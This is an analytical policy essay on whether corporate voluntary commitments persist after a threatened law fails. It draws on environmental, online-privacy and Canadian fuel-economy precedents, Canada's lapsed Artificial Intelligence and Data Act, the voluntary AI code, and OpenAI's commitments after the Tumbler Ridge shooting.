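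They based this on American climate policy. Early in 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a tax on energy. An alliance of about 1,400 lobbies fought it, and by June the White House had withdrawn it. In October the administration published a climate plan built on voluntary programmes and subsidies, including $200 million a year for energy-efficient technology. Johnson & Johnson joined several of the programmes, mainly for practical help such as free software, technical advice and a database of electric motors. The United States missed the plan's goal of returning the country's greenhouse gas emissions to their 1990 level by 2000.

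Companies that join for this kind of help have no reason to leave when a law becomes less likely, because the prospect of a law was not why they joined. They also have little reason to do anything expensive. A long list of signatories may therefore show only that membership is pleasant and requires little of companies.

### Evidence from American polluters

Maxwell and colleagues tested their theory on releases of 17 toxic chemicals, which they describe as unregulated at the time. Total releases fell by 40 per cent between 1987 and 1992. Nobody can observe a regulatory threat directly, so they used membership of two environmental organisations, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council, as a substitute. They compared US states over those six years, measuring releases relative to the output of the main polluting industries and allowing for each state's population, income, and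 land and water area.

States with more members of environmental groups had modestly lower releases. Each extra member per thousand residents was associated with a release rate about 5 per cent below the national average, and the average state had just over two members per thousand. Environmentalists may also prefer to live in clean states, so the analysis used membership levels predicted from factors such as education and voting. That helps only if education and voting do not affect pollution in other ways, which they might.

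Companies also faced a new pressure in the same period. From 1987 a federal law made factories report their toxic releases, and the government published the first figures in June 1989. The companies listed lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day of publication, according to earlier research cited by Maxwell and colleagues. Those with the largest losses later cut their releases more than others in their industries. Campaigners could use the figures to press for regulation, but investors and neighbours could also react to them without any new law. The comparison between states cannot separate the effect of those reactions from the effect of the threat of regulation.

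Under its 33/50 programme, the US Environmental Protection Agency asked companies in 1991 to cut releases of certain chemicals from 1988 levels by 33 per cent by 1992 and 50 per cent by 1995. The targets were not enforceable. *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (Innes and Sam, 2008) reports that 1,294 of the 10,167 companies invited agreed to take part. Between 1990 and 1996, participants cut their releases of those chemicals by 59.3 per cent and non-participants by 42.9 per cent, while releases of other reported chemicals fell by 25.3 per cent.

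The gap of 16 percentage points probably overstates the programme's effect, since companies that were already planning cuts had the most reason to join. An international treaty was also phasing out two of the 17 chemicals, though these made up less than 15 per cent of releases in 1988. Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether the programme had any effect beyond the general downward trend.

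Innes and Sam followed 319 manufacturing companies from 1989 to 1995 and found that the programme reduced pollution. Companies were more likely to join in states with many environmentalists, which fits the theory that companies volunteer to forestall regulation. They also joined expecting fewer government inspections, and participants did receive less scrutiny afterwards, although the EPA had described the programme as "enforcement neutral". Selling directly to consumers, who might prefer greener products, made no apparent difference.

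The threat of a new law probably had little to do with the 33/50 programme. Maxwell and colleagues suggested in 1998 that the programme itself may have signalled such a threat. But two years later, Lyon and Maxwell reported that none of the current and former EPA officials they interviewed had named threats of legislation as important in creating voluntary programmes. They also reported that 33/50 had grown out of requests from big polluters who wanted recognition. Participants could gain easier treatment under a law already in force, the Clean Air Act. An AI developer that signs a voluntary code in a country with no AI law cannot gain this benefit, because there are no inspections under such a law to avoid.

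### Signing under threat and following through

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied whether companies follow through after promising to regulate themselves. Their 2010 paper, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, uses data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators heavily inspected them and their competitors. They were also more likely to if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through.

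The finding on threats is hard to explain with the simple model, in which a bigger threat leads to a bigger promise and the company keeps it. In practice, a company under threat may sign to make the threat go away and then do as little as it can. A company that signs without being pushed is more likely to have wanted the change already, or to have managers who will defend it when budgets tighten. Threats may therefore increase the number of companies that sign while lowering the share that follow through.

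Government pressure can still help, because the same study found that inspection did. When an AI bill fails, the government loses the threat that pushed companies to sign, but it may keep some ability to monitor them afterwards if it still has a public institute that tests models. An institute that needs a company's permission to test is much weaker than an inspector with a warrant.

The finding is limited because Short and Toffel did not assign threats at random, and regulators may threaten the companies they already distrust. The sanctions were also for breaking existing rules, which differs from the prospect of a new statute. In a review of the field, *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, Segerson (2018) notes that some scholars still expect voluntary approaches to work best with a strong regulatory threat behind them. Both views could be right if threats mainly get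 companies to make commitments and inspection mainly gets them to follow through.

### Whether promises help to kill the bill

A company's promise can itself make legislation less likely. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, a regulator has to spend time and political effort to get a law passed. The more companies have already done, the less a law would add, so the regulator tries less hard and the bill becomes less likely to pass. A company that anticipates this will do some voluntary work before negotiations begin to weaken the threat of a law. This early work leaves society worse off if the regulator then settles for a voluntary agreement, but better off if legislation is the regulator's only option.

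Experiments suggest that the public reacts in a similar way. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz asked American voters, environmental activists and government officials about companies that had joined voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter government rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. David Dana and Janice Nadler's experiments on public attitudes to corporate self-regulation raise the same possibility.

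People's answers in an experiment may not predict votes in a legislature, where lobbyists, party leaders and the calendar also matter. Still, these respondents were reacting to voluntary programmes, which companies can generally leave, and their reaction is some evidence against the argument that a promise without binding force should have no strategic effect.

Companies could gain a lot from a promise that makes a law less likely. If a mandate would cost the industry 100 and a promise lowers its chance from 60 to 40 per cent, the promise saves the industry 20 on average, and companies would rationally spend up to 20 on it for that reason alone. That reason disappears once the bill is dead, but a conspicuous retreat could revive the bill. In the second row of the earlier table, a company that had spent 30 would drop its promise because the chance of a new law was only 10 per cent. If breaking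 the promise would raise that chance to 30 per cent, the expected cost of dropping it would rise from 7 to 21, just above the 20 it would cost to keep the promise.

Promises can also help a bill. In California, legislators treated the developers' existing practice as a reason to make it compulsory. The experiments show that companies can weaken support for regulation by acting first, but they don't show that this happened in any particular country. To show that it happened to an AI bill, one would want evidence that legislators or officials gave the voluntary commitments as a reason not to proceed.

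### Which promises should go first

If these theories are right, companies are likely to first weaken promises that are expensive to keep, hard for outsiders to check and not required by any other law. A promise to delay a profitable model is likely to be among them, because keeping it costs more as competitors catch up. Companies are also likely to abandon early the promises they have not yet begun to carry out. A developer that has never hired an outside auditor has no contract to cancel and no staff to dismiss, and few people will notice if it never hires one.

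Companies will probably keep publishing safety reports for longer than they keep up other safety work, because a missing report is easy to notice. Work that a foreign or state law requires will probably last longer too. The text of a commitment may last longest of all, because leaving it online takes no effort and withdrawing it would prompt questions. A company is therefore likely to fall short of a commitment before it withdraws from it.

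How a bill died should also matter. Companies have more reason to keep their promises if the bill ran out of time and its sponsors remain in office than if an election replaced those sponsors with opponents of regulation. If companies behave the same way in both cases, the threat of regulation was probably not what made them keep their promises. If the threat does matter, companies will probably also strengthen their promises when a new bill starts to look likely, before it becomes law.

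Short and Toffel's results suggest a way to test their account against the simple model. If their account is right, companies that made a commitment before anyone threatened them should keep it more often than companies with similar costs that signed while a bill was pending. The simple model predicts no difference, because both groups face the same low chance of a law once the bill has failed. The test could use evidence from online privacy and vehicle fuel economy, where companies also made promises while legislation stalled and the record is longer than it is for AI.

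## Two earlier industries whose expected law did not arrive

Internet advertisers in the United States and carmakers in Canada both promised to regulate themselves while a law on the same subject was expected. Congress never passed the American law, and most of the advertisers' programmes collapsed within a few years. Canada's Parliament did pass its law, but the government left it unused for 25 years. The carmakers still met nearly all their targets, though they were also obeying a law in force in the United States.

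### Online privacy in the United States

In the late 1990s, advertising networks used cookies, small files stored in a person's browser, to follow people from one website to another. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, began holding workshops on online privacy. Congress had already passed laws on health records and children's data, which Swire cites in *The Second Wave of Global Privacy Protection* as examples of the decade's burst of activity. A general privacy law looked possible, and companies responded with their own privacy programmes. *Many Failures* (Gellman and Dixon, 2011) traces what became of those programmes.

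| Programme | Began | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Individual Reference Services Group, for companies selling personal information | 1997 | Closed in September 2001 |
| Online Privacy Alliance, a coalition of more than 60 companies and associations | 1998 | Little or no activity after 2001 |
| BBBOnLine Privacy Program, which certified websites | 1998 | Stopped taking applications in 2007 |
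| Network Advertising Initiative, for advertising networks | 1999 | Down to two members in 2002, revived in 2008 |
| Privacy Leadership Initiative, an advertising and education campaign | 2000 | Handed its work to other groups in 2002 |

The Network Advertising Initiative is the best documented case. In spring 1999 the FTC invited advertising networks to discuss self-regulation, and in July 2000 it endorsed the principles they had written. Members promised to tell people about tracking, let them opt out, and not target them using identifiable information about sensitive medical or financial matters. The FTC still asked Congress for "backstop legislation". Members accounted for more than 90 per cent of network advertising by revenue and advertisements served, but the FTC warned that only a law could bind the other companies, including new ones and any that left the group.

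The threat of a law faded in 2001. A new administration took office in January, and in October the FTC's new chairman, Timothy Muris, said it was too soon to recommend general online privacy legislation. He promised stronger enforcement of existing laws instead.

By then companies were already leaving. In *The Network Advertising Initiative*, Dixon (2007) used archived copies of the organisation's website to count 12 members in November 2000, five a year later and two in both 2002 and 2003. Most of the fall happened before Muris's speech or within a month of it, so the speech is unlikely to have caused it. Companies may have been reacting to the earlier change of administration, or they may have been short of money after the crash in internet shares.

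The count also exaggerates the retreat. One of the 12 original members was a division of another, and two more later merged. DoubleClick, one of the largest networks, never left. Two companies, 24/7 Media and L90, moved from full membership in 2001 to associate membership in 2002, which is a clearer sign of weakening because associates did not have to follow the principles. By 2005 the initiative had 17 associates and only seven full members.

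Dixon doubts that the initiative ever represented a majority of the industry. This is compatible with the FTC's 90 per cent, because the FTC looked at the revenue of advertising networks, while Dixon looked at the number of companies in the wider business of targeting advertisements by people's behaviour. Nobody had a complete list of those companies, but a speaker at an industry conference in 2007 put the number at 50 or more, of which about ten were full members of the initiative.

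Outside checking weakened too. The principles called for independent audits, either through an enforcement programme or separately. The initiative gave the job to TRUSTe, an organisation that certified websites' privacy practices, but Dixon found no public evidence that TRUSTe had audited anyone. TRUSTe published figures on complaints, but in less and less detail. In 2002 it reported how many complaints it received and, for several months, what they were about. From 2003 it reported only the complaints it had resolved, from 2005 only a total, and from September 2006 nothing. Complaints had continued until at least late 2005, as TRUSTe listed 138 disputes in the last two months of that year. During 2005 it was also an associate member of the organisation it was supposed to police.

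The principles stayed the same from 2000 to 2007 while tracking technology changed. They relied on an opt-out cookie, which did not stop companies from tracking people through newer files stored by video software. A member could therefore follow the principles as written and still track someone who had opted out.

Both histories come from the World Privacy Forum, an advocacy group, and Dixon submitted hers to an FTC workshop held to reconsider self-regulation. Anyone can check the dates and membership lists against the archived pages. The verdicts are more debatable, because Gellman and Dixon count any programme that disappeared as a failure, even though one might have closed because a law had made it unnecessary.

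The Individual Reference Services Group gave that reason. Its lawyer said a voluntary programme no longer made sense when the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a financial privacy law, regulated the same information. Gellman and Dixon call this deceptive, because the Act covered financial institutions rather than companies that locate people, and had already been law for almost two years. Their criticism is slightly overstated, since the group's members included three credit bureaus, to which the FTC did apply the Act. But the Act does not explain why the other members needed no programme.

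The Network Advertising Initiative also defended its record, saying in a statement quoted in Consumer Watchdog's *Online behavioral advertising opt-out procedures misleading* that its experience "shows the effectiveness of self-regulation". It made this statement after its revival, which began when the FTC returned to the subject, as the theory of regulatory threat predicts. Several companies joined or said they would join in 2007, once the FTC had scheduled its new workshop. In 2008 the initiative released a new draft of its principles for public comment, which it had not done with the original.

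The revived programmes had more substance, though compliance was uneven. *AdChoices Compliance with Online Behavioral Advertising Notice and Choice Requirements* found that most members met some requirements, but many failed to mark targeted advertisements with a link explaining how to opt out. AdExchanger's *Think Do Not Track Is Defined Think Again* later described the initiative as still enforcing its standards, under a director who had been the FTC's chief privacy officer. The Wikipedia article *Network Advertising Initiative* says that even the World Privacy Forum's founder eventually called the improvements "profound".

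### Fuel economy in Canada

Canada's government and car industry began a voluntary fuel consumption programme in the late 1970s "to avert legislation", according to the Global Fuel Economy Initiative, an international body that promotes efficient vehicles. The programme set annual targets for the average fuel consumption of new cars. Parliament then passed the Motor Vehicle Fuel Consumption Standards Act, which allowed the government to make the targets compulsory. Most official accounts date the Act to 1982, but *Fuel Efficiency of Motor Vehicles in Canada* (Beauregard-Tellier, 2004), a briefing for members of Parliament, gives 1981.

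The Act could take effect only when the cabinet proclaimed it. Manufacturers offered to meet its terms voluntarily, and the cabinet agreed to wait. In a 1997 parliamentary answer reproduced by openparliament.ca, the government said it expected the same benefits at lower cost and had kept the Act as "contingency legislation" in case the programme failed.

The Act came into force on 2 November 2007, although people often say it never did. The government announced plans for binding standards on 2011 models (Government of Canada, 2007). In 2010 it instead used a different environmental law to replace the voluntary targets with compulsory limits on greenhouse gas emissions.

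TransportPolicy.net, a reference site on vehicle rules, lists the targets and results on its page *Canada*. New cars beat the target in every model year from 1978 to 2010. Light trucks, which include vans, pickups and sport utility vehicles, had a target from 1990 and missed it only in 1995 and 1996, by 0.1 litres per 100 kilometres each time. These are industry averages, so a company could have missed its own target even in years when the industry met its target.

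The misses would have cost almost nothing even if the Act had been in force. The Government of Canada's *Motor Vehicle Fuel Consumption Standards Act* (1985) sets a penalty of one dollar per vehicle for every hundredth of a litre above the standard. A company that sold 100,000 trucks and missed by 0.1 litres would have owed $1 million, or $10 a truck. But it could have offset that penalty with credits for beating the standard in the previous three years. With steady sales and trucks of average efficiency, the credits would have cancelled the penalty in both years.

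The targets were also easy to meet. When Parliament passed the Act in 1982, new cars already used 8.4 litres per 100 kilometres on average, which was better than any target manufacturers would face for them in the next 28 years. The strictest, 8.6 litres, applied from 1985 until 2010.

American law explains most of this. After the oil crisis of 1973–74, Congress set compulsory fuel economy standards, with fines for manufacturers that missed them, and Canada adopted the same targets. Manufacturers designed their vehicles for the whole North American market, and Beauregard-Tellier concluded from the industry's testimony that they put American requirements first. The Pembina Institute (2010), an environmental research group, pointed out that Canada's vehicles were also consistently more efficient than American ones. An American-level target was therefore easier to meet in Canada. The Canadian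 government was right to say in 1997 that its programme had worked about as well as the American law, but the programme may have added very little to that law's effect.

The average new vehicle in the early 2000s used more fuel than one from the mid-1980s, even though manufacturers were meeting the target for cars and usually the one for light trucks. Light trucks had a looser target than cars, and their share of new vehicle sales grew from 31 per cent in 1991 to 46 per cent in 2003.

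A later agreement shows how little a voluntary target can require. In 2005 the industry promised to bring annual emissions from cars and light trucks 5.3 million tonnes below a forecast by 2010. Lutsey and Sperling (2007), in *Canada's voluntary agreement on vehicle greenhouse gas emissions*, found that the forecast used data from 1999 and left out changes already under way, such as tighter American truck standards and cleaner fuel. The changes they identified added up to about 6 million tonnes of reductions. If the committee monitoring the agreement credited manufacturers with all of them, the industry could keep its promise without doing anything extra.

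### A review of 161 voluntary schemes

Two cases cannot show how often voluntary schemes work. *Using regulation as a last resort?*, a 2015 report by McCarthy and Morling for the RSPB, a British bird conservation charity, attempted a wider count. They searched the web for terms such as "voluntary agreement" and "industry self-regulation", and found enough information to assess 161 schemes. Just over half were from the European Union, and about two-thirds concerned the environment.

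They scored schemes on whether they met their targets, how ambitious the targets were, and how much of the industry took part. Among schemes with information on targets, 64 per cent achieved no more than half of them, 13 per cent achieved between half and three-quarters, and 23 per cent achieved more than three-quarters. For schemes that instead reported compliance with rules, they applied the same cut-offs to the compliance rate. Schemes did worst on ambition, where 78 per cent of those assessed scored low.

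Each score was 0, 0.5 or 1, and McCarthy and Morling combined the scores both by averaging and by multiplying them. Suppose a programme like Canada's scores 1 for meeting its targets, 1 for participation and 0 for ambition, because the targets only matched what manufacturers would have done anyway. Its average is 0.67, but its product is 0. Multiplying seems better here, because such targets have no effect however many companies meet them.

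Schemes did better when the government had threatened to regulate or had backed them with other laws or financial incentives. Of these schemes, 34 per cent avoided a low score on everything assessed, against 8 per cent of the rest. However, the review had information on such pressures for only 39 per cent of schemes, and it grouped schemes that faced no pressure with those it had no information on. The result is therefore only weak evidence for the theory.

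The RSPB campaigns for environmental laws, and the review argued against the British government's policy of regulating only as a last resort. Three academics commented on a draft, and the scoring rules are published, which makes the review more credible. But a web search is likely to miss schemes that attracted neither praise nor criticism. Some scores relied on companies' own reports, which probably made schemes look better than they were. Only 16 per cent of schemes had scores on all three measures, and in most cases the review could not tell whether a scheme had caused any improvement. The 64 per cent figure suggests that missed targets are common, but it would be a poor estimate of the chance that an AI company will break a particular promise.

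### Why the carmakers kept their promises

The Canadian government could carry out its threat much more easily than the FTC could. It could proclaim the Act without another vote in Parliament, although a stricter standard needed at least two years' notice if a manufacturer objected. The FTC could only recommend a law and hope that Congress would pass it. Canada also had a small, stable group of manufacturers, whereas an advertising company could leave the Network Advertising Initiative almost unnoticed.

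Carmakers were easier to check than the companies that tracked people online. They measured fuel consumption with a standard American test and reported the results to the government, which tested a selection of vehicles itself. Internet users could not see most of the tracking, and TRUSTe's reports did not show whether members were following the principles.

Foreign laws affected both industries, but to different degrees. European law restricted the transfer of personal data to the United States. From 2000, an agreement called Safe Harbor let American companies receive the data if they certified each year that they met certain privacy standards. This gave companies a reason to sign up, and Safe Harbor was still running when Gellman and Dixon wrote in 2011. But three studies between 2001 and 2008 found that many participants were not complying, and the US Department of Commerce, which ran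 the scheme, did little to enforce it. American fuel standards had a stronger effect in Canada because they changed how vehicles were built, and building a less efficient model just for Canadians would have cost manufacturers more.

That also kept the cost of the Canadian promise close to zero. Privacy programmes, by contrast, could cost their members revenue while competitors outside them carried on as before. BBBOnLine required more than most programmes, with independent verification and a formal process for settling disputes, and had licensed only 244 companies by 2000. Gellman and Dixon suspect that these requirements deterred other companies.

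The two industries differed in all these ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of an unused law. The foreign standard is the most convincing explanation for Canada, since manufacturers were already beating the future car target before they made their 1982 promise. Relying on another country's law is risky because that country may weaken it. Canada's later compulsory limits also followed the American ones, and Carrilho notes that the US government proposed weakening its fuel economy rules in late 2025.

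### What is different about AI

Like the car industry, frontier AI has few companies. Fifteen or sixteen made the White House commitments, and journalists and researchers can follow each of them by name, which nobody could do for online advertisers. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, though otherwise critical of AI developers' commitments, says the developers have invested more in safety than any law required. Canada's carmakers did not go that far.

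AI is closer to online advertising in how fast its products change. A promise about a particular test or type of model can become irrelevant, as the opt-out cookie did. Companies can avoid this by revising their commitments often, but each revision is also a chance to weaken the terms.

AI safety commitments are harder to check than those in either industry. A car's fuel consumption is a single number from a standard test, and AI safety has no equivalent. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern AI systems while they are in use, finds that several technical checks need a trusted outside verifier, which an industry regulating itself does not have. It identifies one area where self-regulation has an advantage, which is keeping a model's written reasoning readable so that people can monitor it for signs of misbehaviour.

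The harms also differ in how visible they are. Excess fuel consumption appears in each year's figures, and intrusive advertising draws steady complaints. Serious accidents with frontier models might be very rare, so a developer could drop an important protection and its safety record could still look the same for years as that of a competitor that kept it. McCarthy and Morling advise against relying on voluntary schemes where risks are irreversible or poorly understood. Some of the risks that AI developers name in their own safety frameworks, such as help with making biological weapons, are both irreversible and poorly understood.

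## Canada: the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act and the voluntary code

When the Canadian government sought promises from AI companies in 2023, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act was still only a bill, whereas Canada's carmakers had made their promises under pressure from an Act that Parliament had already passed. The AI bill died in January 2025, along with proposals on cybersecurity, online harms and privacy. The government has since reintroduced the other proposals, but not the AI bill.

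### What the Act would have required

The Act was the third part of Bill C-27, which the government introduced in June 2022. According to Legal 500's *Canada tables Bill C-36*, the first two parts would have replaced the privacy law for private companies and set up a tribunal for privacy cases.

Most of the Act's duties fell on companies that built, supplied or ran "high-impact" AI systems, a term the bill left for later regulations to define. These companies would have had to identify and reduce the risks of harm and biased output, check that their safeguards worked, keep records and publish a plain-language description of each system. They would also have had to tell the minister if a system caused material harm or was likely to. The bill defined harm as physical or psychological injury, property damage or economic loss suffered by an individual.

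The minister could have ordered an audit of a company suspected of breaking these rules, and could have stopped the use of a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. Companies that broke the rules would have faced fines of up to C$10 million or 3 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater, rising to C$25 million or 5 per cent for the most serious offences.

The government wrote the bill before ChatGPT appeared, and the text had no rules for general-purpose models. This was a serious gap, because a model that people use for everything from homework to medical questions has no single purpose that a regulation could label high-impact. In autumn 2023 the innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed amendments that listed seven classes of high-impact use, including hiring, health care and policing, and gave developers of general-purpose systems separate duties.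 Before releasing a system, a developer would have had to assess the harm that foreseeable uses could cause, take measures against it and test whether those measures worked. The developer would also have had to try to make the system's output recognisable as AI-generated.

Parliament never adopted these amendments. In November 2024 the Government of Canada's news release *Even more organizations adopting Canada's voluntary code of conduct* (2024) still described the Act as focusing on high-impact "as well as general-purpose systems". The reference to general-purpose systems rested on the minister's proposals, since the text before the House had not changed. The Act therefore covered frontier models only if one assumes that the committee would have accepted Champagne's proposals.

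### Why it stalled

The House approved the bill in principle in April 2023. According to openparliament.ca, the vote was 203 to 112, with the Conservatives against and every other party in favour. More than eighteen months later, the bill was still in the industry committee.

Civil society groups complained that the government had consulted almost nobody on the Act before introducing it. They also objected that the minister responsible for promoting the AI industry would enforce it, helped by a commissioner picked from the department's own officials. Businesses complained that they would not know whether the law applied to them until the regulations came out. Some critics wanted the government to remove the Act from the bill and start again. Others, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, urged Parliament to pass it quickly and settle the details later.

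Champagne's amendments answered several of these objections, but he released the full text only at the end of November 2023, two months after the committee had begun hearing witnesses. The first witnesses had therefore commented on a version he already planned to change. When members went through the bill clause by clause in 2024, they began with the privacy part and never reached the AI Act.

On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign, and the Governor General prorogued Parliament on his advice. The prorogation ended Bill C-27, though the government could have asked the House to reinstate it when the new session was due to open on 24 March. Trudeau's successor, Mark Carney, called an election the day before, and the dissolution of Parliament removed that option.

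Parliament never voted the Act down, and the immediate cause of its failure had nothing to do with AI. But the Act might have become law before Trudeau resigned if the bill had moved through committee faster. It would have had little effect at first, because the government expected to spend about two years writing the first regulations. If Parliament had passed C-27 at the beginning of 2025, companies would probably have had no detailed duties before 2027.

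### What the code asks for

Champagne launched the voluntary code in September 2023, as the committee began its hearings. It applies to generative AI systems with general-purpose capabilities. Signatories promise to work towards six outcomes: accountability, safety, fairness and equity, transparency, human oversight and monitoring, and "validity and robustness", meaning that a system works as intended and withstands cyberattacks.

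The code's official page (Government of Canada, 2023) lists 18 measures under six headings and marks which ones apply to developers, who build a system, and which to managers, who run its operations. One company can do both. Under the code, developers and managers should take more measures when the public can use the system.

| Number of the 18 measures that apply | Any advanced system | System open to the public |
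|---|---|---|
| Developers | 12 | 16 |
| Managers | 5 | 6 |

The 12 basic measures for developers include red-teaming, checking training data for bias and keeping a database of reported incidents. A developer that opens its system to the public takes on four more: commissioning third-party audits before release, publishing the system's capabilities and limitations, describing the types of data used in training, and offering a free way, such as a watermark, to detect content the system has generated. A manager of a public system has one extra task, assessing cybersecurity risks.

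The code goes further on audits than the Act would have. Under the bill as introduced, the minister could order an audit only with reason to think that a company had broken the rules. The code calls for a third-party audit before every public release, but it does not define "third party", specify what the auditor should examine, or call for the result to be published. A developer could hire a consultant to review its paperwork for a week and reasonably say that it had complied.

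The companies on the list of signatories have also made different commitments, depending on whether they are developers or managers. A bank that runs a customer service chatbot on another company's model is a manager, so it can sign the code and take on only six measures, which do not include an audit.

### Who signed, before and after the Act died

The minister announced new signatories in batches. Ten organisations signed in November 2024, including Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the payments company Interac, bringing the total to 40. Six more, including the bank CIBC and the chipmaker Intel, signed on 6 March 2025, two months after the Act died. The government announced them together with a guide to help managers carry out the code. The official page listed the same 46 organisations in June 2026.

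The six late signatures are weak evidence against the theory that companies volunteer only under threat of a law. The companies may have agreed to sign before January, and in March nobody knew who would win the coming election or whether the winner would bring the Act back. Signing also required little of an organisation that only manages AI systems.

No signatories joined or left the code in the next fifteen months. Companies may have seen no point in joining once the law was gone. A simpler explanation is that the government stopped recruiting. The code had been Champagne's project, and he moved to the finance ministry eight days after the March announcement.

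Cohere, a Toronto company that trains its own large language models, is the signatory closest to the frontier. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft have not signed, so the code does not cover the chatbots that most Canadians use. Several signatories, such as a charity for blind people and a lobby group for technology companies, would rarely release an advanced system to the public.

Cohere, IBM and Salesforce also signed the White House commitments, which include red-teaming, so red-teaming by any of them is poor evidence that the Canadian code works.

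The code does not assign anyone to monitor signatories. It has no provision for reporting, no deadlines and no way to remove a company that ignores it. Outsiders can check a few of the measures, such as whether a developer has published a description of its training data. They cannot see whether it keeps an incident database or whether an auditor examined a model before release, although the public would learn the most about safety from these measures.

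### The bills that came back

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act was one of four Canadian digital proposals that died in January 2025, counting the privacy and AI parts of Bill C-27 separately.

| Subject | Lost bill | Stage it had reached | New bill | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | C-26 | Almost through both houses | C-8 (2025) | Law since June 2026 |
| Online harms | C-63 | Second reading in the Commons | C-34 (June 2026) | In Commons committee |
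| Privacy | C-27, parts 1 and 2 | Commons committee | C-36 (June 2026) | Before the Commons, at second reading when last reported |
| AI | C-27, part 3 | Commons committee | None | No bill |

The cybersecurity bill returned first. *Canada's Bill C-8* describes the new version as "substantially similar" in form. The law firm BLG (2025) dates Royal Assent to 15 June 2026. The government's new powers over telecommunications networks took effect immediately, according to the Government of Canada (2026), while the duties on banks, energy companies and other operators of critical systems will start in phases. Fasken had expected this bill to do best. When Trudeau resigned, it needed only the Commons' agreement to a technical Senate amendment.

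Privacy reform has failed twice. The law firm Gowling WLG traces the effort to Bill C-11, which the government introduced in November 2020 and which died when Parliament dissolved on 15 August 2021. The government brought it back ten months later as part of C-27, which also died. The third version, C-36, followed more than seventeen months after that, on 15 June 2026. The privacy lawyer David Fraser (2026), in *Privacy, Online Harms and Lawful Access*, finds much of it familiar from C-27, including fines of up to 5 per cent of worldwide revenue for serious offences. The official record, Parliament of Canada's *C-36*, showed no second-reading debate by late July, and Rijo (2026), in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*, reported that the bill was still pending when members returned in September.

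The government added the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act to this privacy reform when it revived C-11 as C-27. It left the Act out when it revived the reform again as C-36. Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long awaited federal privacy reform legislation* confirms that C-36 has nothing comparable.

The online harms bill had not completed second reading in January 2025, so it was behind the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, yet the government brought it back. How far each bill had progressed therefore cannot explain why the government did not bring back the Act.

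A change of policy better explains why the government did not revive the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. In May 2025 Carney made Evan Solomon Canada's first minister for AI. Within weeks Solomon said the government would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation and more on making sure the economy benefited from AI. The same party had stayed in office, which normally helps a lapsed bill, but the ministers in charge of this one no longer wanted it.

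The other subjects also had advantages that the AI Act lacked. Canada's privacy law has been in force since 2001, and Fraser says most specialists think it overdue for replacement. He also notes the "enormous political appeal" of protecting children online. Few people would have welcomed a revival of the AI Act's 2022 text. Many of its critics wanted a fresh start, and the minister who sponsored it had himself proposed to rewrite large parts of it.

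Canada may still pass a new AI law. Fraser fully expects a separate bill and predicts that the proposed Digital Safety Commission will oversee it. Bill C-34 would create the commission, and Bill C-36 would expand its role to cover privacy. If both pass, a future AI bill could assign enforcement to an existing regulator, which would answer one of the main objections to the old Act.

### Tumbler Ridge

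In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account for breaking the company's usage policy. Staff reviewed the account and considered telling the police, but they saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence, the company's threshold for a referral. OpenAI banned the account without telling the police. In February 2026 the account's owner carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. After the shooter's name became public, OpenAI discovered that the shooter had used a second account and reported it to the police.

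Solomon called the company to a meeting on 24 February with three other ministers, including those responsible for justice and public safety. They pressed for concrete changes and asked for a direct line between OpenAI and the Canadian police. Two days later Ann O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president for global policy, replied in a letter with four commitments. OpenAI would:

- keep strengthening its criteria for referring users to the police, working with the Canadian government and outside experts
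- set up direct points of contact with Canadian law enforcement
- direct users in distress to help in their own area
- get better at detecting banned users who return, and review from time to time the thresholds at which its systems flag possible violence

The most important change came several months before the letter, when, O'Leary writes, OpenAI made its reporting criteria more flexible because a user planning an attack may never mention the target, the method and the date in a conversation. Under the new criteria, it would have reported the account it banned in June 2025. The change came too early to count as a concession to the ministers, but the promise to keep working on the criteria with Canadian officials can count as one.

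Some of the commitments are also easier to check than others. Police forces know whether they have someone to call, but only OpenAI knows which accounts it reviewed and decided not to report. In the letter, OpenAI promises "transparency" about referrals without saying what it will publish or when. None of the four commitments has a deadline. Some vagueness may be unavoidable, since a lower threshold would send more private conversations to the police, including those of people who were never going to hurt anyone.

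Even if Parliament had passed the AI Act on schedule, it would almost certainly not have applied to OpenAI's decision in June 2025, because the regulations would have taken another two years to write. The case is therefore not proof of what Canada lost with the Act. The voluntary code would not have helped either, because it does not mention the police. It calls for managers to watch for harmful uses and restrict them where necessary, and OpenAI, which had not signed, did both when it found the account and banned it.

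### Did the promises hold off a law?

The government introduced C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026, fifteen weeks after OpenAI's letter. The bill adds AI chatbots to the social media, live-streaming and pornography sites its predecessor covered. According to The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026), it would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and to have protocols for crises involving self-harm, suicide or violence. Fraser explains that chatbots could not pose as humans or as professionals such as doctors, and that companies would have to prevent them from encouraging unhealthy emotional relationships. Penalties could reach C$20 million or 5 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

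OpenAI had an obvious reason to forestall such a bill. Four ministers had summoned it within weeks of a massacre, and experiments by Malhotra and colleagues suggest that even modest voluntary programmes can reduce support for regulation. A sceptic could fairly read the letter as an attempt to show that no law was necessary. O'Leary did not argue that, and called the commitments "only the first step".

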